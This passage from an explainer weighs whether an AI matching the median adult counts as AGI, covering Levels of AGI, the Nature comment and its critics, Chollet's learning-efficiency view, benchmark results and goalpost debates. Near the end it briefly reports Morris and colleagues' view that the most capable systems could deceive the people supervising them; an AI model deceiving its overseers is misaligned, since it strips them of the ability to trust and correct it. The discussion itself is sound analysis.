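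Burnell and colleagues disagree, and would let a system use its built-in tools. They care about what a system can do, not how it does it, and point out that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions. On this approach, a harness that stores and retrieves old letters counts as memory if the system uses it to pass the memory tests.

It is hard to draw a principled line between an ability and a workaround. Reasoning models use their skill with text to make up for what they can't work out in one go, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Few researchers would deduct points for that, and people do the same with pencil and paper. The stronger part of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is the empirical claim that today's substitutes for memory fail on long tasks. If they do, tests of the whole system will reveal the failures, so there is no need to ban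 the tools.

The floor view also needs a list of the abilities that general intelligence requires. Sight isn't one of them, as the historian shows. The ability to store new memories is a stronger candidate, because someone who forgets every conversation needs constant help with work that lasts for weeks. The required level also matters, because a floor at the 10th percentile would exclude a system with no usable memory but not most people, while a floor at the median would exclude nearly everyone.

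Morris and colleagues expect that systems with extreme strengths could transform parts of society long before their weakest abilities reach human level. They also think such systems could replace workers in particular sectors if their other skills are good enough. Employers may therefore care more about a few strong abilities than about generality.

Someone who defends premise 2 by saying that models beat the median person on average must also accept, in premise 3, that a high average is enough for AGI, even if the system can't remember what a client told it last week.

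## Whether matching the median is enough for AGI

Premise 3 is that a system that matches or beats the median human across the domain that matters is an AGI. Suppose a language model did this on every kind of text task, including the tenant's months of letters to her landlord. Many people would still refuse to call it an AGI, and several well-known definitions would support them. Even Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI supports premise 3 less than readers might expect from its use of the 50th percentile.

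### What Levels of AGI requires

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Performance required | General systems at this level |
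|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None yet |

The last column describes the chatbots of 2023. They were Competent at short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they performed no higher than that level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. Mathematics is no longer a reason to keep the best models at Emerging. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that almost no skilled adult could solve.

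The percentiles from Competent upward cover only adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. Let *s* be the percentage of all adults who have a skill, and assume that each of them does better than anyone without it. The median skilled adult then outperforms everyone who lacks the skill (100 − *s*) and half of those who have it (*s*/2), which puts that person at this percentile of all adults:

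100 − *s*/2

By the same reasoning, someone at the 90th percentile of skilled adults is at 100 − *s*/10.

| Share of adults with the skill | Competent, as a percentile of all adults | Expert, as a percentile of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 90th |
| 50% | 75th | 95th |
| 10% | 95th | 99th |
| 1% | 99.5th | 99.9th |

Matching the median adult makes a system Competent only at skills that everyone has. If fewer than half of adults have a skill, the median adult is unskilled, and a system that equals that adult is only Emerging. A system that matched the median adult on every text task would be roughly Competent at reading a website, but only Emerging at drafting contracts or translating Finnish.

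Someone who accepts premise 3 could point out that the full name of the lowest level is "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues place the 2023 announcement by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at that level. But they think many earlier ideas of AGI, including Shane Legg's, correspond best to the Competent level.

"Levels of AGI" also leaves open how many tasks a system must pass. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". According to the paper, the required share of tasks will probably be very high but below 100 percent, because individual people are uneven too. The paper also says that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system hasn't reached a level. These statements are consistent only if some failures are too unusual to matter, and someone has to decide which ones.

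### The argument from ordinary people

The best argument for premise 3 begins with the median person, who can hold a conversation, plan a trip and learn a new card game. Nobody doubts that this person has general intelligence. A system that can do everything they can do should therefore have it too, unless we apply a stricter standard to machines than to people.

The same argument works against any higher standard. If general intelligence required more than the median person has, at least half of humanity would lack it. So any proposed requirement has to be something an ordinary adult could do, such as learning an unfamiliar task from a colleague's explanation. Requiring a Nobel Prize would be too demanding.

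The argument is weaker when the evidence is a list of test scores, because a good score predicts a language model's other abilities less reliably than it predicts a person's. Premise 3 is much more likely to be true if "the domain that matters" covers what the median person can do than if it covers what evaluators have tested.

### The comment in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, makes the most prominent scholarly case that AGI is here. The four academics who wrote it work at UC San Diego in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

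They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They explain general intelligence as sufficient breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (doing well in those domains). They give no exact threshold for "sufficient" and rely on clear cases. For example, people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

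The definition leaves out several things that people often demand of AGI. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues require neither perfection nor mastery of every field, since no individual has either. A system also doesn't need to think the way people do or surpass them. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- the Turing-test tier, which covers basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert tier, which covers gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
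- the superhuman tier, which covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In Chen and colleagues' view, leading models had reached the first two tiers. The second is far above the median person, so their case doesn't depend on premise 3. They point out that we normally require little evidence that other people understand things. We infer it from how people talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to treat machines the same way.

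This is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor concluding from a rash and a fever that a child has measles. The observation is broad, skilled behavior, and the proposed explanation is general intelligence. The main rival explanation is that models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. If models did only this, they should fail at truly new problems, so success on such problems favors general intelligence as the explanation.

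Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections, along with philosophers' reactions. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by comparing models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but only when asked. Such an oracle, they argue, would be intelligent even without any initiative. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories and assert them confidently.

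Will Conner, one of the commenters, thought the oracle example showed too little. It may persuade us that a passive system can be intelligent, but it leaves open whether such a system can be *generally* intelligent. That might require forming new goals when circumstances change. For example, the tenant has to notice that her landlord has stopped replying and decide, without being asked, to do something else. Ordinary adults can do this, so premise 3 has to account for the requirement.

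Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but say that requiring a body is biased because having one is a human trait. They could avoid the problem by saying that moving around isn't a cognitive task, though they would then need to define "cognitive".

The comparison with false memories also drew criticism from a reader who doubted that a language model could reliably say which topics it is shaky on, as a philosophy professor usually can. This is a better objection than a count of errors, because Levels of AGI requires a system to know when to ask for help, and that includes knowing the limits of its knowledge.

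### Do the methods matter?

Some critics would not infer intelligence from behavior, however good the behavior became. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) says that Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence, which relies on "cognitive" tasks, is circular if cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence. He also finds the definition too broad, because a definition based on performance can't separate intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't separate it from pyrite.

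Feser thinks we already know that AI only imitates intelligence. He compares it to stage magic. A magician's methods can produce only the appearance of magic, so nobody considers real magic as a possible explanation for a trick. Similarly, he argues, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so improving the programs only makes the imitation more convincing.

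This argument applies to neurons too, since they respond to chemical and electrical signals, not meanings. Feser has an answer because he doesn't believe that matter alone explains human thought, but readers who reject that view have little reason to accept his conclusion about computers. Readers of his post also asked which tasks, if any, a computer could never do. If there are none, his objection concerns the word "intelligence" and doesn't affect the practical importance of such a system.

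The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous, without relying on a view about the soul, that a huge table listing a good reply to every possible message could in principle pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴²⁹ possible messages of 300 characters, while the visible universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that no one could build the table, but says its size doesn't affect the argument. Once we know that something unintelligent can produce the behavior, we should also consider what we know about the behavior's source. He compares this to judging fruit by its appearance, which works well until someone starts selling convincing fakes.

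He is right that behavior alone doesn't prove intelligence. But a language model is far too small to store a reply to every possible message, as the table does, so it must work out many of its answers another way. Whether that counts as thinking is still an open question.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for their behavior. We do have another explanation for language models, he argued, because we know they work by statistically predicting the next token. He would accept that a system is AGI only if it did something this mechanism couldn't fully explain.

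No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does is produced by a mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, and it would be odd to conclude from that discovery that nobody is intelligent. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, also told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it does so, much as knowing that a chess player moves pieces to win doesn't explain how the player chooses the moves.

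Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

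Equal scores don't show this difference, but it would matter to anyone who relied on the answers. The researchers found it by watching what the models did in uncertain cases, and an evaluator can add such cases to the test and compare the results with the median person's. The experiment is therefore a much better argument for broader tests of behavior than for giving up on behavior as evidence.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, objects to the question more than to the answer. It treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. The post also points out that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term associated with superintelligence and science-fiction robots. This second point bears on premise 3, because the argument from ordinary people shows at most that a system is artificial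 and generally intelligent. People who use "AGI" for something more powerful can accept that and still deny that AGI has arrived.

### Equal scores, unequal learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and how much experience it has had. On this view, skill at a task isn't enough, because developers can raise it with more training data or by building in the answers.

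Suppose a lawyer and a language model both score 60 percent on a test of contract law, and the legislature then rewrites the law. The lawyer reads the new statute, tries some cases and scores 60 percent again within a few weeks. A model that can't learn from experience keeps giving the old answers until its developers retrain it or someone puts the statute in its prompt. The original test measured what each had already learned, but not how well each could adapt to the change.

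Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models need far more examples than children do by pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess because its rules stay the same. If they changed every two years, the fast learner would be a master half the time, and the slow one would never become one. Most jobs are more like this second case, since clients, laws and software all change.

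Morris and colleagues include learning for a similar reason. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so it must be able to learn skills it wasn't given. Ordinary adults easily meet this requirement, since they learn new procedures at work all the time.

Some critics hold AGI to a harder standard, one that no human meets either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that language models are competent on particular distributions of tasks, meaning the mix of prompts and tests that people happen to give them, and that this doesn't extend to generality across all possible distributions. But people also lack that kind of generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that nearly all human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. We also can't dodge softballs while hovering in place or work out a hundred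 digits of pi in our heads.

Some evidence suggests that models can now learn new tasks quickly. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover each game's rules, and Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on nearly all levels. This is the kind of learning from little experience that Chollet asked for. But Astra learned within single games, with a harness that kept its reasoning available. The result doesn't show that a model can keep using what it learns for months, as a worker must after learning which clients want detail.

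Premise 3 should therefore require a system to match the median person at learning new text tasks from about the same instruction and practice, as well as at the tasks it already knows. This change makes Chollet's objection much weaker, but it also makes premise 2 harder to establish, because almost no studies comparing models with workers measured learning.

### A short program that passed IQ tests

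In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of under 1,000 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It couldn't have written a letter or followed a story. The program is a better counterexample than Maudlin's table because someone built it. It shows that beating the average person on a respected test of intelligence isn't enough for AGI.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that IQ puzzles work as a test for people because scores may go along with broader abilities in humans, but the same correlation can't be assumed in programs. Today's language models score above the human average on such tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think this establishes AGI.

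The obvious difference is breadth, since language models can also summarize a lease, write a program and discuss a novel. How strongly this suggests general ability depends on whether developers prepared the models for each test. Suppose a narrow system has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the human average on any kind of task its developers didn't prepare it for. If the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the average on five such tasks, so a system that does so probably isn't narrow. But if the developers trained it on examples of all five, a narrow system could pass easily, and the result would be very weak evidence of general ability.

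Marcus and his colleagues believe the second case is common because so much money now depends on benchmark scores. One remedy is to keep the tasks secret. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs a task that neither the AI system nor its human competitor sees beforehand. A model that matched the median person over many such tasks would have done something the 2003 program could not.

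An unrestricted judge can also look for weak spots. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but a few odd failures are compatible with AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, because their abilities follow an unfamiliar pattern. People misjudge lengths in optical illusions that they could check with a ruler, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Many failures on a randomly chosen set of ordinary tasks would be serious evidence against AGI.

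### Definitions that require more than the median

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform people, not just match them, at most economically valuable work. Those people are presumably the ones who do the work, since an employer hiring a translator doesn't consider applicants who speak only one language. Morris and colleagues think the charter's standard corresponds best to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

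The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used an even more explicit standard, requiring AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If 1 percent of adults work in an occupation, that professional is at about the 99.9th percentile of all adults at that work, and the AI would have to surpass someone like that in every such occupation at once.

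No human meets either definition, so neither can be a requirement for general intelligence. They were designed instead to describe a system that could change the economy, and an employer has little reason to replace a good accountant with software that does accounts as well as the median adult. Someone who wants to know when large numbers of jobs will be at risk should use a standard like these and ignore premise 3.

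Economic standards can also leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which Morris and colleagues note may have no clear market value. They would also count a system's capability for valuable work even if legal or social reasons kept it from doing that work. Marcus and colleagues cite modest productivity gains and disappointing returns on companies' AI investments as evidence against AGI. Those figures depend on how well firms have adopted AI as well as on what it can do, so they are weak evidence about intelligence.

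In late 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might do by the end of 2027. Some are within reach of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of a new video game. Others require a specialist, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases or writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The three hardest are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery.

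According to AGI Society, success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. To reach eight, a system would have to complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks. The median adult would probably manage three or four of the ten.

This makes the list a reasonable test for general intelligence but a poor definition of it. A system that passed would have shown great breadth, but one that failed might still be as generally intelligent as nearly everyone alive. When Marcus responded to Jensen Huang's announcement by pointing to the list, he gave a good reason to think that Astra hadn't passed a very hard test, but he didn't show that Astra isn't an AGI.

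### Who moved the goalposts?

Forrester says Marcus moved the goalposts when he switched from his own definition to the bet, and considers moving them the biggest recurring mistake among independent critics of AGI claims. Marcus and his colleagues say the other side moved them. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who announce its arrival have weakened the term to mean high scores on benchmarks.

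The dates partly clear Marcus. The bet was public almost two years before OpenAI released Astra, so he can't have designed it to exclude that model. Four of its ten tasks resemble ones he proposed alone in 2022. He dropped the fifth, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, and this made the bet easier for systems without bodies. But the definition he signed in October 2025 was newer than the bet. Choosing the harder of two existing tests once a model is doing well has much the same effect as inventing a new one.

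IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that for decades, people considered passing the Turing test nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI. Few critics changed their minds when GPT-4.5 passed. But in 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A text-only standard for AGI is much easier to meet than the one the field began with.

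Changing a test can also be reasonable. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but then engineers built chess programs that could do nothing else. The sensible conclusion was that chess had been a bad test. A critic who drops a test should be able to name the missing ability and explain why the test didn't measure it. Chollet does this when he objects that a system can score high and still learn poorly.

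Checking a new requirement against ordinary adults helps here too. If the latest model and the median person both fail it, the critic who proposed it has probably moved from general intelligence to something greater. If most people can meet it but the model can't, the critic may have found a real gap. Believers in AGI can make the opposite mistake by dropping a requirement that nearly everyone meets, such as remembering last week's conversation, because models do poorly on it.

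### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

In September 2026, AGI Society compared what is known about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, which was already true before the current models existed. The tests differ greatly in what they require, and most people would fail several of them.

| Test | What the system has to do | Would the median adult pass? |
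|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Seem human in a typed conversation | Yes |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Yes |
| Robot Student Test | Take university courses and earn a degree | In many cases, no |
| Nilsson's Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Only a small share of them |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Complete at least eight of ten | No |

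The tests in the first two rows are the most relevant to premise 3, because they require something ordinary people can do. The coffee test needs a body, so anyone who limits the domain to text will exclude it. AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

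Astra's results were strong but uneven. Besides its mathematics score, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands. AGI Society treats results like these as evidence about several components of general intelligence and notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on other components.

A company can't add up the abilities of several models and credit them all to one. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the solution is correct, it weakens Marcus and his colleagues' argument that AI's mathematical successes mostly reflect rapid searching through known techniques. But an unreleased internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check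 it.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* went further and doubted that a language model is a definite thing that could have intelligence at all. Two conversations with the same model share no memory, and the name "GPT-5" reflects a company's decision about where one product ends and another begins. Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by naming the exact model, harness and settings they tested. The comparison with the median person then applies to that combination, and a different harness needs a new test.

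### Doing without the label

Some researchers would rather stop asking whether a system is an AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any formula for overall intelligence is arbitrary, since equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of "general intelligence" in AI meaningless. He accepts the statistical factor behind human test scores, but compares it to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

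The alternative is to publish a profile of a system's abilities and set a threshold for each effect that people care about. People can then decide how to use the system without knowing whether it is an AGI. A court deciding whether to accept filings written by AI needs to know how often they cite cases that don't exist. A company deciding whether to let a model answer clients for six months needs to know how well it remembers those clients.

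The right comparison group would then depend on the decision. If the tenant can't afford a lawyer, she would otherwise write the letters herself, so a model that writes better letters than the median adult could already be worth using. Her landlord's insurance company employs lawyers, so it should compare the model with them.

Risks can also depend on performance thresholds. Morris and colleagues associate the Expert level with large-scale job losses, and the two highest levels with many of the most extreme risks, such as systems that deceive the people supervising them. Below Expert, they expect more of the danger to come from human misuse. They also warn that the order in which abilities arrive matters, since a system that became expert in chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A profile of its separate abilities would show this imbalance, which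 an overall verdict of "AGI" or "not AGI" would hide.

Dropping the label has drawbacks, however. Thresholds cover only the effects that someone has thought of. A system that can learn almost any text task will also be useful or harmful in ways nobody has listed, and we should expect this from a system we know is general. A profile could include a row for learning new tasks, but readers would have to understand that this row affects all the others.

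Some agreements also depend on the term "AGI". According to Scientific American, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that Microsoft would keep the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Under the agreement, a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The panel would have to answer yes or no rather than give a profile of the system's abilities, so it would need to choose tasks, a comparison group and a passing score. Billions of dollars for the two companies would depend on those choices.
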